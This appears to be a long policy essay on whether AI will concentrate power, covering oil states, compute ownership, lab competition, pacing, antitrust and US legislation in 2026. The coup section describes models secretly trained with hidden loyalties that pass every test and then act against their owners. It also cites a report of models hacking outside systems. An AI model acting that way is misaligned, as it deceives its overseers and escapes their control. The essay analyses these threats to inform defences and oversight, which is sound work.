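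Kulveit and colleagues think that much of people's power could pass to AI systems without anyone planning it. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a government does the same to keep up with other governments. Leaders still appear to be in charge at first, but in the worst case they too lose control of an economy that runs mostly for AI's purposes. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent this, because each owner would still have a reason to hand over more decisions.

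Drago and Laine worry that AI will give the states and companies that control it less reason to look after ordinary people. In their view, powerful organisations do so because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. In their example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer earns anything from educated citizens has no financial reason to pay for one.

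An elected government would still have a political reason, because parents vote. Drago and Laine list this reason themselves, but it is also the main objection to their argument. They reply that people without money struggle to make demands, and that a country that taxed AI to support its citizens could fall behind countries that did not. They also think any escape probably requires democracy, which makes sense only if votes can still give citizens some power when their labour does not.

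Carvalho warns about the human elite that AI would create. He argues that the important question is who controls the people who control the AI. He compares this elite with feudal lords. Feudalism was brutal, but a lord still needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and had obligations to them. A family that owned a car factory could one day convert it to make robots, and the robots could grow the family's food, build its houses and teach its children. The family would then have no employees or customers, and few transactions for a government to tax.

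In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine imagine a state that collects plenty of tax from AI companies and has no reason to spend it on people. Carvalho imagines the opposite problem, in which the state cannot collect enough tax because the rich have left the taxed economy or moved their profits abroad. His example of a family with a robot factory is extreme, since even robots need chips, metals and energy that few families could produce themselves.

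Bell and Korinek make much weaker assumptions. In their account, a large rise in income inequality would be enough to start a loop of rising inequality and weakening democracy, even if AI did not replace nearly all workers and the elite still needed them. Inequality weakens democracy by giving the wealthy more influence, encouraging corruption and making voters angrier, which helps populists.

| | Who gains power | What AI has to do first |
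| --- | --- | --- |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems and the institutions they run | Replace people in the economy, culture and government |
| Drago and Laine | States and companies that control AI | Provide most of their income in place of people's work |
| Carvalho | A small economic and political elite | Do nearly all work that elites need from other people |
| Bell and Korinek | The wealthy | Make incomes much more unequal |

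Bell and Korinek's loop is the most plausible over the next few years, because it could begin with AI much like today's. People have ways to counter it, and Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, public money for election campaigns and letting citizens decide parts of public budgets directly. The other accounts describe worse outcomes but depend on AI replacing nearly everyone, including the people who enforce the law.

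The differences also affect which remedies could work. Carvalho treats competition policy as the most important economic measure, and breaking up large AI companies would help against the elite he describes. It would do little about the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, since smaller companies would face the same pressure to hand decisions to AI. Giving the state more control over AI might restrain private owners, but it would increase the danger of a government that no longer needs its citizens.

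### Do oil states show what would happen?

Some governments already rely on income, such as oil revenue, that depends little on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine compare AI with oil for this reason. If rulers neglect people they do not need, we would expect oil-rich countries to be less democratic than others.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross analysed data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments tax little and spend freely, so their citizens demand less say in how they are governed. These governments can also afford strong security forces. Finally, their citizens are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs in which workers elsewhere learned to organise.

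Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in 2011. Oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for older reasons, such as a weak state or a history of conquest, so comparing them with other countries could make oil look like the cause when it was not. They therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to test whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared it with neighbours that lacked such resources. They found no general harm to democracy, and in many of their tests resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

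Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 using the same data, and found that oil did hold back democracy from around 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. This reconciles much of the disagreement, although dividing the data at a date chosen afterwards makes a finding less certain.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that the government itself receives. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, so the United States today is not much like an oil state. It would become more like one if taxing or owning AI companies brought in so much money that the government no longer needed other revenue, even if the aim was to support people who had lost their jobs.

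Existing institutions also make a large difference. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, when it found oil in the 1960s. It saved much of the income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it is still among the world's most democratic countries. The leading AI companies outside China are in countries that were democracies before AI, as Norway was before oil.

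But Norway is only a partial test, because oil provides about 30 percent of its government's revenue and most adults still work and pay tax. Its success shows that a democracy can survive a great deal of unearned income, but not what would happen if the other 70 percent of revenue also stopped depending on citizens' work.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are closer to that situation, though neither started as a democracy. Each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers of generous oil states like Oman provided public services to win support because they faced a threat of revolt.

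Rulers who fear their people may therefore still treat them well, even without needing their labour. But Omanis got clinics and schools without getting control of their government. Someone who judged a future AI economy only by its living standards would miss citizens' loss of political control.

AI could be worse than oil in some respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. But oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies earn much of their money from businesses that need customers at home. If those customers became poor, many AI companies would lose income. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could eventually trade mainly with one another, in land, energy, computing power and robots. That is possible, but such an economy would be very different from today's.

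### Can people who do not work still hold power?

Retired people are a counterexample to the idea that political power depends on labour. They do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians take care not to offend them. In every year but one since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by at least the highest of inflation, average pay growth and 2.5 percent. They do this largely because pensioners are numerous and vote.

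Someone who believes that influence comes from labour can reply that pensioners earned their claims by working. Their children still work, and nearly every worker expects to retire, so a government that cut pensions sharply would anger people whose labour it needs. None of this would protect citizens in a country where almost nobody worked.

The reply is reasonable but hard to test, because every country with pensioners also has workers. Long-term unemployed people offer some evidence for it. They have fewer allies among workers than pensioners do, and governments cut their benefits more readily. But they are also a smaller group and vote less, so their political weakness may have nothing to do with work. Mass unemployment would at least make them a much larger group.

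Courts, constitutions and habits of fair play also restrain rulers. A judge can strike down an illegal tax whether or not the taxpayer has a job, but the ruling has force only if officials and police carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials use some judgement in applying the law and can refuse orders, and replacing them with AI could remove that check. A country could protect it by requiring people to hold these posts, even if AI could do the work more cheaply.

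Elites also disagree among themselves and look for allies. The Conservatives who passed Britain's 1867 reform had helped defeat a milder Liberal bill a year earlier, which looks more like a contest for votes than a united elite giving in to a mob. Owners of AI companies also have conflicting interests, as do the many businesses that buy from them. As long as elections decide who governs, rival factions will have to offer voters something, whether or not anyone needs their labour.

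Drago and Laine give all of these objections the same answer, which is that elections, courts and fair play developed while states needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They expect these institutions to decay once that need has gone, because countries that spend heavily on people will lose out to countries that spend on machines. Institutions do change when circumstances do, but a change that takes two centuries is a different problem from one that takes 20 years. There is no historical example of people's labour losing its value while they kept the vote.

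Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports both sides of this question. Extending the vote was meant to turn the temporary power workers had from threatening revolt into lasting power. British workers did not have to keep rioting after 1884 to keep their votes, and in the original model democracy never ends once established. On that reasoning, people who win rights while they are strong can keep them after they become weak. This also suggests that workers who expect AI to weaken them should ask now for a say in decisions, rather than for payments that somebody could later stop.

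But the model assumes, without explanation, that democracy is permanent. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption and let the rich mount a coup when democracy costs them too much. They find that very unequal democracies are the least secure. AI that made a country much more unequal would give the rich more reason to attempt a coup.

The rich may not need a coup to keep power in a democracy. In another model in Acemoglu's lectures, a small elite spends money on political influence, and after a country becomes democratic, it increases that spending just enough to cancel the voters' advantage. A smaller, more united elite gets its way more often. If the country can limit what such spending achieves, voters keep part of their advantage, so rules on lobbying and campaign money could matter more as AI fortunes grow.

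Whether voters without jobs could keep their power therefore depends on how hard it would be to overrule them. Soldiers who might disobey, judges with secure posts and political rivals ready to take the voters' side all make it harder. AI could make it easier by replacing the soldiers, even if office workers such as claims handlers all kept their jobs.

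## Does the race concentrate power in a few companies or spread it?

If employers and governments come to need ordinary people less, much of the influence those people lose will, according to the argument, go to a few AI companies. Economists would usually expect competition to spread power instead. When bakeries compete, customers can leave one that overcharges and new bakeries can open, so no bakery has much power over anyone.

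But competition can also reduce the number of companies in an industry if they compete by spending. Suppose AI developers together earn $120 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and share it equally. If keeping a model competitive costs $10 billion a year, the market can support 12 developers. If rivalry raises that cost to $40 billion, the market can support only three. Those three may compete hard and make almost no profit, yet nobody else can afford to join them. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Where spending on research or advertising wins customers, a growing market can lead to bigger budgets rather than more companies.

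The race could therefore keep AI cheap and still leave control of the most capable models with a few companies.

### Who has the computers

Ownership of computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners.

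OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, the systems that choose what people see on social media, and much else.

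The leaders' share of computing power is growing, however. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's supply tripled in 2025. If two companies that together hold 20 percent of the supply kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the supply kept tripling, they would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and the supply may not keep tripling.

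To stay in the race, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At its third-quarter rate of sales, it would need 13 years to take in that much. Its October prospectus listed seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount, even if it never uses the computers, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

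A newcomer can rent computers, but only if suppliers believe it can pay. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Elon Musk's xAI shows that a very rich founder could still enter the race. It started in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its two data centres in Memphis had the computing power of about 550,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first centre and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Google also supplies computers to Anthropic while competing with it. When such a contract ends, the owner can decide whether its rival keeps the computers, so the leading companies are less independent of one another than they appear in a ranking of their models.

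### What a four-month lead is worth

Rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can test, and companies may hold back stronger ones, as Anthropic did for a while with Claude Mythos Preview. The secrecy that Fudenberg and Koh see as an obstacle to pacing also concentrates power, because a company's own staff can use a better model than anyone else can buy, and the public has no reliable measure of the difference.

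Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead much more valuable. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another on the same path. If the amount of research their AI can do in a day doubles every year, the leader's AI does about 26 percent more than its rival's. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to a month, the leader's AI does 16 times as much.

The lead is still only four months, so the rival reaches the same point four months later unless the leader uses the time to pull away. The leader could sell better products and buy more computers with the money, stop releasing its best models so that rivals have nothing to copy, or sabotage its rivals.

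Automated research would also make computing power more important. Today a small, talented team can partly make up for having fewer chips. Once AI does the research, a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many automated researchers, and the smaller company's talent matters less.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead, but they name stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that rivals cannot easily copy. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its ideas leak. But rivals cannot get a data centre through a leak, so if computing power comes to matter more than ideas, AI will look more like chip-making.

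### Months behind, and much cheaper

So far the followers have kept up fairly well. Epoch AI has measured their lag in several ways.

| Comparison | Average or estimated lag |
| --- | --- |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in hacking and cyber defence, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
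| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last comes from its comparison of the two countries. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

For most businesses, being a few months behind the best model matters little. An insurer that takes two years to reorganise its claims department can use last spring's best model. In 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

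The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy are using Chinese models because they are cheap, perform near the frontier and can be freely customised. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

How well the followers keep up depends largely on the leaders, though. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, or got better at stopping rivals from copying their outputs, the followers would lose that source of progress. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a crackdown on such copying, combined with chip export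 controls, could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. All these lags exclude the leaders' unreleased models, so the real gap is longer.

The House committee sees the spread of Chinese models as a new concentration of power in Beijing. It calls free distribution a strategy to make other countries dependent, and compares it with the cheap telecoms equipment that small American carriers kept buying from Huawei after Congress's warnings. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government does, though it may still depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

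### Who keeps the money

A company with a lot of market power can charge well above its costs without losing its customers. Anthropic does not look like such a company yet. It lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 and went from a profit to a loss in the middle of 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
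| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Competition may be passing the gains from AI on to customers. The prospectus gives some direct evidence that it is, because price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher.

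The loss is weaker evidence because it includes $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which excludes these charges and share-based pay, was 15 percent. A company may also accept losses now because it expects to dominate later, and investors who were expected to value Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion must be counting on large profits.

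Much of the money goes to the companies that own the computers. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, nearly half of its revenue. Epoch AI estimated in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent since the start of 2026. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term rentals. So competition among developers may lower the price of AI for customers while enriching the few companies that own most of the chips.

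### Power that prices do not show

Political and coercive power matter to citizens as well as market power. Political power is the ability to shape what governments do. Coercive power is the ability to force people to do things, through violence or threats such as shutting down a hospital's computers. A company that earns nothing from its customers could still have coercive power if it held an AI model that can break into most of the world's networks.

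Competition can spread coercive power as well as restrain it. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after Firefox's developers had published fixes but before users received them. Each working attack cost roughly $1,000. Anyone who can run the model can remove its safeguards. Releasing such models takes an advantage away from the leading companies, but it gives the same capability to criminals as well as citizens, and it does nothing to help voters control their government.

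The greater danger to democracy would come from coercive power that only a few people had.

### Could a few people use AI to seize a state?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Their argument needs four premises:

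1. Seizing a state takes the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work.
3. A few people could control that AI and shut everyone else out.
4. Courts, armed forces and rival powers would not stop them in time.

The first premise has good historical support. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But other coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. That makes human refusal a weaker protection than it first appears, but it also means a plotter with machines would not have to replace a whole army.

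The second premise is a forecast. AI can already do some of the hacking and planning, but holding a capital city would take large numbers of armed robots or drones, and somebody would notice a company building them. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to buy such weapons themselves, so plotters would only need to take control of them. Competition between states makes these purchases more likely. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and they warn that a race will push commanders to delegate more than they can oversee.

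In support of the third premise, Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, so that the models pass every test and then act against the army that bought them. Insiders could also keep for themselves an AI far better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone else's.

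Auditors can sometimes find a hidden loyalty in an AI model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Someone who planted a real hidden loyalty would conceal it more carefully, and might also control who can audit the model.

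Competition is the best objection to the third premise. If other companies are only months behind, a government under attack can use their AI to defend itself. The plotters would have to act within those months, which is enough time for a devastating cyberattack but probably not enough to build a robot army. Recursive self-improvement weakens this objection, since AI that can do 16 times as much research might find unforeseen ways to win.

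The AI might also disobey. A developer can train its models to refuse to help with a coup, although anyone who controls the training can reverse that. Plotters who could not fully trust their AI would be taking a great risk, because they would have to give it real power after removing the people who could stop it. That risk would deter a cautious person, but if a reckless one went ahead, the AI itself might end up in control.

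Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who is trying to seize power. The head of an AI company would face an army, a police force and foreign governments, some of which have nuclear weapons. An elected leader already commands the army and the police, and could use AI to replace officers whose loyalty is in doubt a few at a time, giving a lawful-looking reason each time. The argument is therefore much stronger for political leaders than for company heads acting alone.

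Competition among AI companies may even make it easier for a political leader to concentrate power. If one company refuses to supply an AI that obeys the president in everything, a competitor can take the contract. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would stop one company from secretly controlling the army, but all of the suppliers might obey the same president. Davidson and colleagues also propose outside audits and rules on how governments may use AI, which address that danger more directly.

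### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

Merging the leading AI companies would end the rivalry that makes them rush, but it would also give one organisation the exclusive control that a coup requires. The companies could slow down without merging. The common rule in Gan's model binds three separate companies, which could still compete on price and reliability and expose one another's misconduct.

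A common rule could still entrench the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite the critics Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents and the extra profits they earn because others cannot compete. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

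Companies have agreed to go slowly for bad reasons before. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of conspiring for 16 years to delay pollution-control devices. No carmaker had to spend money on better devices if none of the others did. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Anthropic's accounts show how an AI developer could profit from a similar truce. If all developers cut back on research together, each could rent fewer expensive computers, or use more of them to serve customers, without falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this motive because it assumes development is free, so it may make pacing look like more of a sacrifice than it is.

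Supporters of pacing can reply that a policy may benefit both the companies and the public. They can add that pacing would delay a possible source of harm, whereas the carmakers delayed a remedy for it. The companies' chance to profit from pacing is still a good reason to let people outside the industry write the rules.

The form of the limit would greatly affect competition. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower's scores 60.

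| | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Nobody may exceed 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | As little as 0 |
| Nobody may grow by more than 50 percent | 150 | 90 | 60 |

A slowdown that caps capability lets the follower catch up, while one that limits growth preserves the leader's advantage. The pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model works like a cap, because a company that is behind goes at full speed while the leader waits until either safety or its rival catches up. A cap would also help newcomers, since chips improve and reaching the same level costs less each year. A well-designed slowdown could therefore spread power more widely than the race does, provided inspectors can see the leader's internal models as well as its products.

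Other rules would favour incumbents even under a ceiling. A $50 million audit would take less than a thousandth of Anthropic's annual revenue at its current rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in annual sales. Rules that apply only to the largest developers, as some of California's do, avoid most of this problem. Licensing would make it worse if existing companies helped decide who gets a licence.

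Open-weight models give customers the best protection against the leading companies, since nobody can raise the price of a model that people already have or take it away. But developers can't recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Banning open-weight models above some level of capability would remove the leaders' cheapest competitors where the leaders are strongest. Requiring developers to delay releasing such models would reduce competition less. Open-weight models are already about half a year behind the leading models at hacking, and a rule could keep that gap from shrinking while software companies use the leading models to find and fix flaws in their products. How much this delay protected users would depend on how quickly they installed the fixes.

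## Can elected governments still control the companies and the pace?

Capping AI capability or delaying open-weight releases requires a government willing to do so. Most Americans seem to want something of the kind. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent of adults in an October AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said its pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier said it would be good to slow AI development.

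President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development, and Congress has mostly left the decision to him. This looks like a failure of democratic control, but it could also mean that voters care more about other issues.

### How much do voters care?

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to prioritize protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half said that promoting innovation was very important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development is competition with China, the goal the public rated lowest.

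People can tell a pollster that every goal is important, because answering doesn't require them to give anything up. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still vote on prices or health care. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want slower AI, but only two would change their vote over it. If a politician who opposes the AI companies would lose donations worth three votes, she does better by siding with the companies, even though most of her voters disagree.

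Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to switch to. Two thirds of adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI, but few think either party handles it better.

People can see data centres and blame them for higher electricity bills. Communities across the United States have opposed them, and they became an issue in major races before the November elections. When reporters asked Trump whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans, he said the companies would make communities "happy" and contribute a great deal to them. Local opposition can delay construction without a national law on AI, although a company may build somewhere else.

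Governments also ignored majorities long before AI. For years, most Americans have supported background checks for all gun buyers, but Congress has never required them. The gap between opinion and policy on AI is therefore weak evidence that AI has damaged democracy.

### What the companies signed

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it.

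The text makes every company responsible for the safety of its own technology. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
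2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

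A company that broke a public promise might still face a lawsuit for deceiving its customers, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust", the accord's term.

The administration argues that companies understand their own models best and can start at once, while a law could take years and be out of date when it arrived. The companies can change their standards at their next meeting. Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety, which would give them a commercial reason to keep their word. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said it was "because they're outstanding people."

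Critics doubt that good people are enough. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety above their share price. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer would not have solved that problem, because a team that finds a fault still needs executives to listen. The fourth layer might have, if the team could take its warning to directors willing to overrule the chief executive, but the accord lets the company choose those directors. Even thorough audits would do little about the pace, since in Gan's model they make a race safer without slowing it.

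The government also reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of June 2 and which it has kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish it. Officials may have good reasons to hide how they test a model for dangerous skills, but they could publish what companies must submit and what happens to a model that fails. Without this information, voters cannot tell whether the reviews restrain the companies.

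### Amodei's plan

In September, two weeks before the accord, Amodei had proposed going further in three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could also catch a company that secretly broke an agreement on pace.

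In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. The third step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

In November, Amodei turned this into a five-principle outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over research on its own successors. He still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

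A government could limit the speed of AI development by requiring companies by law to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. If AI could produce an improved successor every 30 days, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about 12 to about 8. If each generation took only a week, the same wait would cut the number from 52 to about 17. With this wait, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however fast AI research became.

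So a waiting period barely affects slow progress but greatly restrains very fast progress, which is what someone worried about a runaway process would want. Companies could partly avoid the restraint by making each generation of models a bigger advance. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a new model, since developers update their models constantly.

### Why companies can't just agree to slow down

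Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The obstacle is antitrust law, which protects competition.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed not to train more capable models for six months, customers would miss the better products that competition would have brought. Courts could fine each company up to $100 million and send executives to prison for up to ten years. Customers could also sue for three times their losses.

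The companies would reply that the agreement made everyone safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument and held that an industry may not decide for itself that competition is harmful. Congress can still make an exception to the law.

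The rule has a sensible purpose, as the carmakers' agreement to delay pollution controls showed. Companies can still lawfully slow down on their own, or jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development and then obey that limit if it becomes law. They can also usually agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which is closer to the accord's terms. Agreeing on when to train or release models carries much more legal risk.

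The government could remove some of the antitrust risk of an agreement to slow down without a new law on AI. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an agreement, although customers and states could still sue. In 2020 the government used emergency legislation to protect competing medical suppliers from antitrust claims while they coordinated the supply of scarce protective equipment. But an administration that opposes slowing down has no reason to offer AI companies either kind of help.

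### What Congress has considered

Hours before the accord appeared, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

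The Republican senator Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz is working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been the most supportive of such bipartisan talks.

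The disagreement only partly follows party lines. Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing before deployment. CBS News reports in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to legislation.

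Warner's bill would control releases more than development. Before starting the 45-day period, a company could still use a new model internally for as long as it liked, including to build the model's successor. The bill would give the government time to find a dangerous product before customers received it, but would do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic has written its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

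That standard would be hard to meet. A model that might help a terrorist in two years is dangerous without posing an imminent threat, and the company would know far more about the model than the government's lawyers would. But requiring the government to persuade a judge also protects companies from a president who wants to punish a critic, which is a plausible risk. Amodei's five principles, published a month later, go well beyond blocking individual models.

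### Rules that already bind

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The same dispute has divided Congress for two years. A federal law can set minimum rules that states may exceed, or it can stop states from going further. The companies and the Trump administration argue that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and slow American companies down. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements, but an order cannot repeal a state law by itself. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal for Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

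Opponents object that this would remove the only binding American rules before anything replaces them. They have won so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the industry had lobbied for the moratorium.

California's SB 53, which requires transparency reports and risk assessments, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, takes effect in January 2027. The penalties are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

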